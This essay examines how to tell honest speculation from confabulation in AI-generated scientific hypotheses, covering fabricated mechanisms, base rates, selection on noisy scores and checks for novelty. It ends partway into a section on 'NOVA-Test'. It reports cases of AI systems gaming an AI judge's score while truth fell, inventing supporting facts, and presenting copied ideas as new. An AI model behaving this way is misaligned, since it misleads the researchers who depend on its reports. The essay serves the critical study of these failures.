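# Telling productive speculation from confabulation in AI-generated scientific hypotheses

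## What separates speculation from confabulation?

A hypothesis is a proposed claim about the world or about mathematics that nobody has yet tested or proved. Computer programs have produced hypotheses since the 1960s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out molecular structures from chemical data. Many of the newest systems use large language models. AI systems now propose drug candidates, disease mechanisms, materials and mathematical conjectures much faster than anyone can test them. One system, Robin, proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) counts Robin among the systems that can form hypotheses with little human direction.

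Scientists therefore have to judge most of these proposals before anyone knows which are true. Some are productive speculation, which openly goes beyond the evidence but rests on accurately reported facts, and which an experiment or a proof could show to be wrong. Others are confabulation, which fluently presents a made-up fact, source or mechanism as though it had a basis. The two can look exactly alike in print. "Hallucination" is a broader and looser term for any false or unsupported model output.

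### How a language model arrives at a hypothesis

Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the temperature setting controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, with higher values bringing more variety and more errors. If a researcher asks for a new treatment for a disease, the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows such requests, naming a target, a pathway, a drug and a reason. Asking can be useful because the combination may be one that nobody has published.

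A language model's basic procedure, predicting text, has no step that checks a statement against the world. Developers add such steps around it, but the model still produces its sentences by prediction. Some systems search the literature first and tie their statements to what they find. King describes one of these, Co-Scientist, in which several agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses.

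This is why good prose is weak evidence here. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If a biologist writes a confident, detailed paragraph about an obscure protein, the detail is some evidence for the claims, because writing it usually took reading or laboratory work. A language model can produce the same paragraph just as easily with or without any basis for it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give an example from LLaMA 2 Chat, now an old model. They asked it what the protein STARD10 does. STARD10 transfers lipids, the family of molecules that includes fats. The model answered that it restrains the mTOR pathway, a set of proteins that governs cell growth. On further tries, the model linked the protein to cell movement, then to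 the shuffling of genes in meiosis, then to fat metabolism in the liver. All four answers read like a textbook, but only the last is anywhere near the truth.

Confabulation is commonly attributed in part to training. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, training objectives reward fluent answers over well-judged refusals to answer.

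### A word from neurology

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first described confabulation in 1889, in patients with amnesia, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*. He called it "pseudo-reminiscences". Later writers such as Bonhoeffer, Wernicke and Kraepelin introduced the present name, according to Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues' *Confabulations (I)* (2011). *Confabulations (I)* also quotes the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch, who described confabulation as an "honest lie" because the patient says something false and believes it.

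Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, discusses Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of the brain. When asked how long he had been married, Henry said four months, though it had been thirty years. When asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted. They were not, but the claim let him keep his first answer.

Memory loss alone apparently doesn't explain confabulation. Psychiatric Times notes that in Korsakoff's syndrome, confabulation usually fades while the memory loss remains. This is a problem for the early theory that patients simply fill gaps in their memory. One rival theory holds that confabulation also involves a failure in whatever normally checks a memory against reality.

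Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed the word "confabulation" for language models in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, and de Boer and colleagues defend the choice. A hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. But like a person who confabulates, it produces plausible material where information is missing, with no intent to deceive. The likeness is only in behaviour, since a language model has no personal past to misremember.

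Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations in a narrower, technical sense, as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the G12C form of the KRAS protein and sometimes incorrectly names the G12D form. The definition excludes errors that a model has learned from bad data and repeats consistently, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. It suits the researchers' aim of detecting confabulations by asking the same question many times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning.

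Defining confabulation as wrong output is awkward for judging hypotheses, because nobody yet knows whether a hypothesis is wrong. A model can also be right by luck, as when it correctly says G12C on one run but says G12D on the next, with no better basis for the first answer. Philosophers who study human confabulation ran into the same problem. Bortolotti defines it by poor grounding, because a person without access to the evidence may still say something true by accident. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, calls this "veridical confabulation" and gives the example of a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, on little or no evidence, and who did have it, undetected.

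Bernecker finds poor grounding an inadequate criterion too, since some genuine memories lack justification and some confabulations have it. He looks instead at causal history, asking whether the person would seem to remember something different if the past had been represented differently. This test applies fairly well to a model that cites papers. If the model would have written the same sentence had the cited paper reported the opposite, the citation is decorative, even when it happens to be correct.

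### The conjecture and its basis

A scientific proposal contains a conjecture, which is the new claim, and a basis, which is everything the proposer reports as already known. The conjecture may turn out false without anyone being at fault, so a false hypothesis can still be good speculation. The basis may be thin or uncertain, but the proposer must not make it up. A hypothesis with an invented basis is a confabulation, even if it turns out to be true.

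Don Swanson's 1986 work is a good model of honest speculation. According to King, Swanson connected evidence about fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes, when no publication directly linked fish oil to Raynaud's. He conjectured the link from evidence already in the literature. The proposal would have been sound even if fish oil had helped no patients.

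The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this kind of reasoning a name, abduction, and a form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets it out in three steps, which in plain words are:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be no surprise.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The reasoning can be good even if A, the conjecture, turns out to be false. But C must actually have been observed, because otherwise there is nothing to explain and no reason to suspect that A is true. The link between A and C in step 2 must also be real. A language model can make up C and the link as fluently as it proposes A.

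Peirce thought that new ideas come from abduction. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second step of Peirce's three-step argument, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. At most, the three steps select ideas that deserve a closer look. Frankfurt doubted that they do even this well, since infinitely many hypotheses may account for any fact. The encyclopedia replies that accounting for a fact is easier than explaining it satisfactorily, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do the latter. Frankfurt's worry becomes practical when software can write thousands of accounts, because it is then easy to produce a proposal that would account for the data.

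### One proposal, line by line

The proposal below is invented, except for its worst line, which a real model generated. It concerns sirolimus, a drug doctors give to stop the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney.

| Line of the proposal | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sirolimus inhibits mTORC1, a protein complex that promotes cell growth and the making of fat. | Established fact | Standard pharmacology, with many sources |
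| STARD10 is a protein that transfers lipids. | Established fact | The reference answer in the test by Farquhar and colleagues |
| STARD10 also inhibits mTORC1. | Fabrication | Taken from LLaMA 2 Chat's answer, which changed each time the question was put |
| Liver cells with too little STARD10 will therefore have overactive mTORC1 and make too much fat. | Inference | Follows from the lines on sirolimus and mTORC1, so it is only as good as the fabrication |
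| Sirolimus will reduce liver fat in patients who have little STARD10. | Conjecture | Goes beyond everything above it, and may be false without fault |
| In mice bred without STARD10, sirolimus should lower liver fat more than in ordinary mice. | Inference | A prediction, which gives the conjecture a way to fail |

The fabricated line reads as well as the true one above it and, if anything, is more impressive because it is more specific. Without it, the argument about liver cells fails, which leaves no reason for the conjecture.

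An honest writer could keep the idea by writing "suppose that STARD10 restrains mTORC1, which no study found so far has examined." The proposal would then be speculation resting on two conjectures, and the sensible first experiment would change. Before breeding any mice, researchers could remove STARD10 from cells in a dish and see whether mTORC1 becomes more active.

If sirolimus does help these patients, but for an unrelated reason, the conjecture is true even though the case for it was a confabulation.

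### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Many philosophers would call the fabricated line harmless. Karl Popper held that how an idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logic of science, which concerns whether the idea is testable and how it fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* places this view alongside Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Laudan, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, reads Reichenbach as assigning whatever bears on the truth of a hypothesis to justification and everything else to discovery, though people often take the two for stages of research. On either reading, someone who thinks the fabricated line is harmless can argue that the mouse experiment will settle whether the hypothesis is true.

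This is right as an account of when to accept a hypothesis. If a good trial shows that sirolimus works, we should accept that it does, whoever or whatever suggested it. If a test takes almost no effort, as when a computer checks a finished mathematical proof, the origin of the idea hardly matters.

Most tests are expensive, however, and somebody has to choose among them. Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that this choice needs standards of its own. As *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) explains, scientists in the context of acceptance decide which theory to treat as if it were true. In the context of pursuit, they decide what to work on, and can rationally choose a theory less believable than its rivals. Peirce had already written that "Proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while verifying each one takes time, energy and money. Fischer weighs what an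 experiment could teach, how likely it is to succeed, and what it costs, though he concedes that philosophers' criteria have given little help with weighing these considerations against each other. Nyrup, in a thesis that builds on Peirce, argues that generating hypotheses should be held to the same standard as choosing among them, which is whether the results are worth pursuing.

A false basis can mislead a laboratory when it chooses what to test, because the estimate of a test's chance of success comes largely from the basis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proposals with a real mechanism behind them succeed one time in ten, and proposals without one succeed one time in two hundred. A laboratory with money for twenty tests picks twenty proposals that describe a mechanism. If every mechanism is real, it can expect two successes. If half are fabricated, it can expect about one, and it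 could not have identified the fabrications from the wording of the proposals.

The laboratory could protect itself by ignoring every basis that a model supplies, but it would also lose the information in the accurate ones. Without the evidence behind it, a proposal like Swanson's is hardly worth more than a random pairing.

Fabrication also distorts what people learn from the result. If the mice improved, the experimenters would probably take the improvement as support for a link between STARD10 and mTORC1, and others might build on it. Bortolotti describes a similar harm in people, whose ill-grounded explanations often lead them to adopt further ill-grounded beliefs.

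### Four ways to fail

Invented support, as in the STARD10 line, is plainly confabulation. The support may be a mechanism, a measurement or a paper that does not exist, and a reader can often detect this only by checking each statement against its source.

A proposal may also present an old idea as new. If a system suggested fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome today as an original idea, its facts and reasoning could be correct, but Swanson proposed the same treatment four decades ago. A claim of novelty is a factual claim about the literature, and a model can generate one without checking.

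Other proposals conflict with what is known. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a treatment plan that the early chatbot model GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organised, but it called for starting antiretroviral drugs at once. A randomized trial had shown that more of these patients die if they start the drugs immediately than if they wait. A proposal can also hide a conflict by leaving out a known fact. Sirolimus often raises the level of fats in the blood, and a sound version of the liver proposal would have to mention this.

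The remaining failure is untestability, which is easy to miss because vague claims rarely contain an identifiable error. For example, no trial could contradict the claim that "sirolimus restores metabolic balance in susceptible patients," because any patient who failed to improve could be counted as not susceptible.

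## Are more novel hypotheses less likely to be true?

The claim that sirolimus "restores metabolic balance in susceptible patients" is too vague to refute. If a system instead proposed that sirolimus will cut liver fat by at least a fifth within six months in patients with little STARD10, the claim could fail in several ways. The drug might have no effect, the effect might be too small or too slow, or it might not depend on STARD10. Each added detail gives the claim another way to be wrong, since "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone.

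According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that a theory becomes less probable but easier to test as its content grows. He therefore thought that scientists should want theories with more content, and he rejected the common view that the more probable of two theories is the better one.

He also wanted theories that come close to the truth. Anyone can make the liver claim less probable by adding "and the effect is twice as strong in patients born in March". The longer claim has more content and a trial could refute it, but nobody has a reason to run the trial.

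Novelty, meaning that nobody has stated or shown the claim before, tends to lower the odds for a different reason. Scientists have studied most fields for decades, and they usually start with the ideas that the evidence favours. Much of what is left is therefore what they thought unlikely, though some of it is what they never considered. Swanson's fish-oil conjecture, for example, was new even though the published evidence already favoured it.

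### How large is the trade-off?

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more novel hypotheses are less likely to be true. Its system, Theorizer, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to write general laws about topics in AI research. The researchers asked for accurate laws in some runs and novel laws in others. In each case, the model worked either from its memory alone or from up to 100 papers on the topic. Another model then derived predictions from each law and checked them against papers from the following six months.

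| Aim | Worked from | Predictions that later papers supported | Laws with at least one relevant later paper | GPT-4.1's own estimate that the law holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% | 67% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% | 76% |

Asking for novelty greatly lowered the success rate, but lowered it much less when the model had papers to work from. GPT-4.1's confidence fell far less than its success rate, so it was most overconfident about its most novel laws.

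The figures for novel laws are uncertain because hardly anyone had tested such laws. The 34% is based on only 34 laws. Journals also publish fewer negative results than positive ones, which probably inflates the figures in every row.

*HindSight* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same pattern. It scored AI-written research ideas by how closely they matched later published papers. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to have a match (a correlation of −0.29). But an idea without a match may still be true, and other people are unlikely to arrive at a very original idea soon.

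### When is a long shot worth testing?

The considerations that Fischer weighs in choosing experiments fit together in a standard rule from decision theory. Test a hypothesis when

p × V > C

where p is the probability that it is true, V is the value of finding out that it is true, and C is the cost of the test.

Two hypothetical proposals would each cost $50,000 to test. One, a small change to the dose of an existing drug, has a 50% chance of being right and would be worth $80,000 if it is. Its expected value is $40,000, so the test isn't worth running. The other, a new treatment, has a 1% chance of working and would be worth $20 million if it does. Its expected value is $200,000, four times the cost of the test.

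Novelty affects V as well as p. A claim everyone already accepts may be almost certain, but nobody learns anything from confirming it. If the success rates Jansen and colleagues found held for all of Theorizer's laws, a novel law written from papers would need to be worth only about 1.5 times as much as a safe one to be the better bet at the same cost. For laws written from memory, the ratio would be about 2.6.

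The rule doesn't provide a way to estimate p, and for long shots the decision depends heavily on it. If the new treatment has a 0.1% chance of working, its expected value is $20,000 and the test loses money. Few people can tell a 1% idea from a 0.1% idea by reading it. V is also easy to inflate, since anyone writing a proposal can claim a large benefit. A laboratory therefore needs an outside guide to p, and the obvious one is how often similar proposals turn out to be true.

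### Why the starting pool matters so much

The base rate is the share of hypotheses in a pool that are true before any filtering. A filter, such as an expert, an AI judge or a computer simulation, might pass 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. The 20% is its false-positive rate.

If 2% of 1,000 hypotheses are true, 20 are true and 980 are false. The filter passes 16 of the true ones and 196 of the false ones, so about 7.5% of the 212 that pass are true. The table gives the same calculation for other base rates. Its last two columns are for the case where a laboratory then tests everything that passed, using an experiment that detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none.

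| True at the start | True ones passed | False ones passed | Share true among those passed | Share true after a positive experiment | Share true after a second positive experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 88% | 99% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 57% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 199.6 | 0.8% | 11% | 67% |

In every row, passing the filter multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by four (80% divided by 20%), but odds that start very low remain low. To make half of the passed hypotheses true in the 2% pool, a filter that keeps 80% of the true ones would have to pass only about 1.6% of the false ones. Telling a system to be more adventurous moves it down the table, so a filter that worked well on cautious proposals may then pass almost nothing but false ones.

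Even so, the filter is worth having. It reduces the number of hypotheses a laboratory drawing on the 2% pool would test for each true one from 50 to about 13, although it also discards four of the 20 true ones.

Generating more hypotheses doesn't raise the share that are true. Ten times as many proposals from the same source bring ten times as many true ones, but also ten times as many false ones. The supply of hypotheses is no longer the bottleneck. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced a full research paper every 2.3 hours.

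A second filter of the same quality would raise the share of true hypotheses in the 2% pool from 7.5% to about 25%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Two language models may not meet this condition. King warns that models trained on similar literature can repeat the same errors, and recommends deliberately using different data and search methods.

Experiments also let some false hypotheses through, which is why the table continues past the first positive result. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that in science generally, the chance that a published finding is true depends partly on the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field investigates. A field that tests many long shots will therefore publish many false findings, even if every experimenter is careful. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in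 *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, replied that repeating the work helps a great deal. They cited a survey which found that, of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that had been studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

### Picking the best of a thousand

A laboratory with 212 hypotheses and the budget to test five will rank them by some score and test the top five. Any such score combines a hypothesis's merit with some error. The top-ranked hypothesis usually has both high merit and an error in its favor, so its score overstates its merit.

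The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best-scoring of ten proposals will have a score of about 3.4 and a merit of about 0.7, while the best-scoring of 1,000 will have a score of about 7.2 and a merit of about 1.4. Searching a hundred times as many proposals doubles the winner's average merit, but its score overstates that merit by 5.8 rather than 2.8.

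A laboratory that knows roughly how noisy its scores are can correct for this. In the example, the best estimate of a proposal's merit is one fifth of its score. The laboratory can also rescore the shortlist by an independent method before running experiments. Kong and colleagues note that AI-generated ideas can look promising and then weaken when someone carries them out. Some weakening is to be expected when ideas are selected for high scores on a noisy measure.

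Random error in a score only makes the top-scoring hypotheses look better than they are. But if the score rewards a trait that is more common in false hypotheses, choosing by it can leave a laboratory worse off than choosing at random. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested what happens when developers tune a system to score well with an AI judge. They used two large tables of results from training neural networks, so a computer could look up whether any claim was true. A typical claim was that adding a certain operation to a network helps less when a particular connection is missing.

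Yang and Shi had an AI model rewrite the instructions for proposing claims, over several rounds, to raise the judge's combined score for novelty and quality. The score rose, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46–68%. The winning instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. The ban doesn't fully explain the drop, because in one of the tables only 35–43% of the remaining claims were true, compared with 80–96% of claims of the same kind that models produced when simply asked. Yang and Shi tuned only one set of instructions this way, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

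The same study also found a case in which a model's claims became more surprising without becoming less accurate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then, in a separate request, kept the ten that best fitted a rule, which asked for claims that it rated as likely but expected other models to rate as unlikely. Of the claims it kept, 83% were true, compared with 79% when it simply wrote ten. The number of true claims that other models had rated below 50% rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per batch. The evidence is thin, because the gain came from one model on one table and depended heavily on about ten recurring claims. It also isn't clear that the model followed the rule, because when Yang and Shi asked it separately, it rated many of the kept claims as unlikely.

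### Does hallucination help discovery?

Some researchers think that hallucination is useful because new ideas and false statements come from the same process. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, explains the connection by analogy with drawing a curve through a few fixed points, where many different curves would fit. A model that always draws the smoothest curve is predictable and never suggests anything new, while one that lets the curve swing widely between the points may suggest something new or something absurd. Burger concludes that the capacity to hallucinate is integral to these systems' creativity.

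This is a good argument for letting models guess, but not for letting them invent facts. In Burger's picture, the fixed points correspond to the facts a hypothesis is based on, and the curve between them to the conjecture. A model can make a wild conjecture that still fits accurate facts. Inventing facts makes more conjectures possible, but they answer a different problem.

Experiments have produced little support for the stronger claim that false statements themselves help. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on a task from early drug discovery. The researchers gave seven language models, most of them small and all now old, molecular structures written as strings of characters and asked for descriptions in plain English. Most of the descriptions disagreed with reference descriptions from a specialised model. The researchers then added each description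 to a prompt that asked a yes-or-no question about the molecule, such as whether it blocks HIV replication. The five datasets they used also covered toxicity, side effects and entry into the brain.

They scored the answers by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a molecule with the property above one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The results table covers three sources of descriptions for each of the seven models, and the descriptions beat the bare string of characters in 12 of the 21 pairings. The largest gain took Llama-3.1-8B from about 42% to 58%, but accurate text from PubChem, a public chemical database, took the same model to 64%. On average across the datasets, the error-filled descriptions beat the PubChem text for only one model, Falcon3-Mamba, which rose from slightly below guessing (about 45%) to slightly above it (54%).

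It isn't clear that the errors caused even these gains. The descriptions also contained some true statements, and the researchers didn't test irrelevant text of the same length. When they raised the temperature, the descriptions became less accurate, but the predictions changed by less than three percentage points and in no steady direction. If the errors were causing the gains, more errors should have made a difference. Of the descriptions that helped Falcon3-Mamba, 85% contained mistakes about the molecule's structure, but that figure means little without knowing how common such mistakes were in the descriptions that didn't help. The models were also classifying known molecules, which is a different task from proposing a new drug.

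A more modest version of the argument is that a system should speculate freely and then criticise the results. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026), a study by a secondary-school student in Spain, tried this with several language models. For eight rounds, one model proposed ideas at a high temperature and another criticised them using web searches. The study compared the full system with four simpler versions and with a single direct request. It covered two problems, removing salt from seawater and breaking deadlock in a parliament, and used one of them twice with different random seeds. It repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 180 runs.

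The main measure was "structural validity", the share of ideas that were specific, feasible, logically possible and not duplicates. A direct request scored 0.411 and the full system 0.444. The best result, 0.656, came from asking a model to revise its own answer. The full system did produce the rarest combinations of fields, and some of its ideas look better to a reader. For desalination, the direct request produced a scheme for pumping seawater with magnetic fields, which doesn't remove the salt. The full system proposed trapping water in crystals that exclude salt and then floating the crystals off.

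These numbers are weak evidence. The 180 runs cover only three cases, an AI model judged feasibility, and no expert read the ideas. The full system also made many more calls to the models than the direct request did. Most importantly, the study never varied how much the first model made up, so it can't show whether making things up helped. Rodríguez Álvarez doesn't claim that it did, and concludes that speculation becomes useful only with grounding and evaluation.

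*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested three ways of reducing hallucination, including having a model look things up and having it check its own draft. None had a consistent effect on convergent creativity, the ability to find solutions that work, which suggests that models don't need to make things up to find such solutions. This leaves open whether the methods made the ideas less varied, but workable ideas matter more to someone choosing what to test.

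### "Hallucination" in protein design

Protein hallucination is an effective technique in biology, and "hallucination" there doesn't mean confabulation, though people sometimes cite the technique as proof that hallucination is useful. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and researchers have trained neural networks to predict the shape from the sequence. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* explains that designers run such a network inside a search. They start with a sequence, change it, predict the new shape and check the network's confidence in the prediction. Changes that raise the confidence guide the search, which after many steps arrives at a sequence that should fold stably. In the version that *Scaffolding protein functional sites using deep learning* calls "constrained hallucination", the predicted shape must also contain a particular working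 part, such as the site where an enzyme acts.

The resulting sequence is all conjecture. It cites no papers and reports no measurements, so it has no supporting evidence that could be fabricated. It can fail only by not folding or not working, and a laboratory can test both by making the protein. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* reports that in the original work, 62 of 129 tested designs dissolved properly and showed the predicted type of structure. Crystals of some of the proteins closely matched the predicted shapes.

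The network's confidence is still a noisy score, and the search maximizes it. The technique succeeds because designers treat its output as a list of candidates and check them by other means before making them. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 74% of some 28,000 designs passed checks that used other prediction programs. In *Deep learning–enabled scaffolding of spatial arrays of PfCSP epitopes*, a project based on a protein from the malaria parasite, 167 searches yielded 46 designs that passed the computed checks, and the researchers picked 19 of them for the laboratory.

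### Generating candidates and generating evidence

Burger recommends asking what would happen if a hallucination went unnoticed. If a model proposes a bad drug candidate, a laboratory wastes some time and money on it, which Burger compares to following up a bad idea from a weak student. An experiment still tests the idea before any conclusion is published. But biologists also use generative models to produce data, for instance to fill in missing measurements or replace a control group. An error in that data can lead to a false discovery.

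Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to ten mice but can measure a protein in only six of them, and a model fills in the other four values. If the model's training data suggested that this drug lowers the protein, it will tend to fill in low values. The analysis may then find that the drug lowers the protein, partly because that same hypothesis influenced four of the ten values.

Such errors are hard to spot because they rarely appear as separate, suspicious results. Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that the usual problem is "real data having been corrupted by hallucination" somewhere in a long chain of processing. For example, *From descriptive to generative*, a review of methods for mapping gene activity across a tissue, notes that models used to fill the many gaps in the raw measurements can produce patterns with no biological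 cause. It recommends independent validation before anyone treats such patterns as findings.

Invented data can sometimes be detected because they are too neat. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared measurements from a real electrical circuit with ones generated by a language model. The real voltage, current and resistance deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, because separate instruments make separate errors. The generated values agreed with it to about sixteen decimal places. Few biological measurements obey a law that exact, so this check isn't usually available.

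Burger suggests a safer use of synthetic data, in cases where errors would hide effects rather than create them. If a model generates a comparison group that varies more than real controls would, a treated group has to differ by more to stand out. The study may miss real effects, but it is less likely to find false ones. This depends on the errors adding variety, because generated controls that are too alike would make ordinary differences look like discoveries.

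Invented records can also be harmless when nobody draws conclusions from individual records. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* examined synthetic versions of 12 large health datasets. Hallucinated records were often very common, but they mostly did not make models trained on the data worse at predicting patients' outcomes. Invented data matters less when predicting outcomes from thousands of records than when deciding whether one drug changes one protein.

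When the errors do create effects, a smaller share of the hypotheses that pass testing will be true. In the earlier example, where 2% of the pool was true, 57% of the hypotheses that passed both the filter and one experiment were true, assuming the experiment wrongly showed an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. If generated data raised that rate to 20%, the share would fall to about 25%. Repeating the experiment would normally reverse most of this drop, but not if the laboratory ran the new measurements through the same model, which could repeat the mistake.

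## How can anyone tell that an AI-proposed idea is new?

An unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing because a true result would be so valuable, but it is worth far less if somebody already has the result. If a journal had already reported the treatment in the earlier example in 1987, the laboratory would have spent its $50,000 repeating an experiment. Someone therefore has to check whether the idea is new, and the answer depends on whom it is supposed to be new to.

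An idea is new to the model if it was in neither the training data nor the prompt, new to the user if the user has never come across it, and new to the literature if nobody has published it. Fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome would be new to most people who ask a chatbot about cold fingers, but it has long been in the literature and is probably in the model's training data. A model can also work out a result that was missing from its training data but was published decades ago in an obscure journal. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

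Users know whether an idea is new to them, but their surprise is poor evidence that it is new to the literature. People are most easily surprised outside their own speciality, where they know least about what others have published. It is harder to establish whether an idea is new to the model, because developers rarely publish their training data. Asking the model whether it has seen the idea before doesn't settle the question, because its answer is also generated text.

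Unpublished work makes it even harder to tell whether an idea is new. For example, Google's Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how certain genes spread between bacteria, but a London laboratory had already reached the same explanation and not yet published it.

### Searching for earlier work

The simplest way to check whether an idea is new is to search a database for its keywords. One such idea is that sirolimus will reduce liver fat in patients who have little STARD10. A search for "sirolimus" and "STARD10" could miss a paper that tested this idea but used their other names, "rapamycin" and "PCTP-like protein". Including synonyms in the search helps, but the searcher can include only the ones they know.

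Embedding search depends less on exact words. A language model turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The computer does the same with the proposal and compares it with every stored abstract, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. This search would probably connect sirolimus with rapamycin. However, it compares texts by topic rather than by claim, so "sirolimus lowers liver fat" and "sirolimus raises liver fat" will usually score as very similar. Two descriptions of the same method may score as unrelated if they use the vocabularies of different fields. If the index holds only titles and abstracts,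 the search will also miss results that appear only in the body of a paper.

Next, an expert or a model breaks the proposal into parts and checks which of them the closest earlier papers already contain. One paper might report that rapamycin lowers liver fat in mice, and another that mice without the protein STARD10 handle fat abnormally. The only new part of the conjecture would then be that the drug's effect depends on STARD10. Patent examiners follow a strict version of this procedure. They reject a claim as not new only if a single earlier document contains every part of it, and they ask separately whether a new combination of known parts was obvious. Some AI systems reduce the comparison to a novelty score, which may disagree with experts' ratings. The comparison also can't reveal overlap with a paper that the search missed.

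Experts can recognise an old idea under a new name, and they remember talks and theses that no database holds. But most of them know only one field well, so they can miss an idea that is already known in another. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a mathematical model by Mary Tai for finding the area under a patient's blood-sugar curve. The model was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in calculus courses. The referees presumably knew diabetes well but did not recognise the rule.

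All of these methods miss some earlier work. Many old papers exist only as poor scans, or mention the relevant result only in passing. A paper in Russian or Japanese may be missing from the index, and an expert who reads only English won't know it. Patent offices usually keep applications secret for the first 18 months. Failed experiments often go unpublished, so an idea can look new because several people tried it, found that it didn't work and didn't report it. This is another reason to expect apparently new ideas to be true less often.

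### Asking experts to find the source

Researchers who evaluate AI-written ideas usually ask experts how novel and feasible the ideas seem. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents didn't acknowledge their sources.

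The instructions readers are given probably matter a great deal. Readers asked to rate an idea's novelty can give it a high mark because nothing similar comes to mind, while readers asked to find a source will search for one. A search can still miss the source, so some of the 38 documents not identified as copied may have been copied too. But people told to look for resemblances may also find some that another reader would dismiss. With only 50 documents, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 14% to 37% for the share copied. The language models are also old, and the figure by itself doesn't show that they borrow more than human researchers do.

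The copied documents got past the automated plagiarism detectors built into the systems. Gupta and Pruthi also ran controlled experiments in which they had a language model plagiarise ideas, and found the detectors inadequate at catching them. Deliberate copying is a fair test because the experimenter knows there is something to catch. Most plagiarism software looks for matching wording, which a language model can easily change while keeping the method.

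A search that finds no earlier paper is only partial evidence that an idea is new. Suppose that a quarter of a system's proposals are already in print, and that a search finds the earlier paper half the time. Of 1,000 proposals, 250 are old, and the search misses 125 of them. Those 125 and the 750 new proposals all seem new, so one in seven of the proposals that pass the search is old. If experts then find the source for half of the 125, about one in thirteen of the proposals that still seem new is old.

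The problem gets worse if developers tune a system to produce proposals for which the search finds no match. The system can meet that target by proposing new ideas or by describing old ones in unusual terms. As with the AI judge that Yang and Shi used, the score could rise while the quality it was supposed to measure fell.

### NOVA-Test

*NOVA-Test* (2026) builds the comparison with prior work into a procedure for rejecting weak hypotheses. A hypothesis has to pass three gates:

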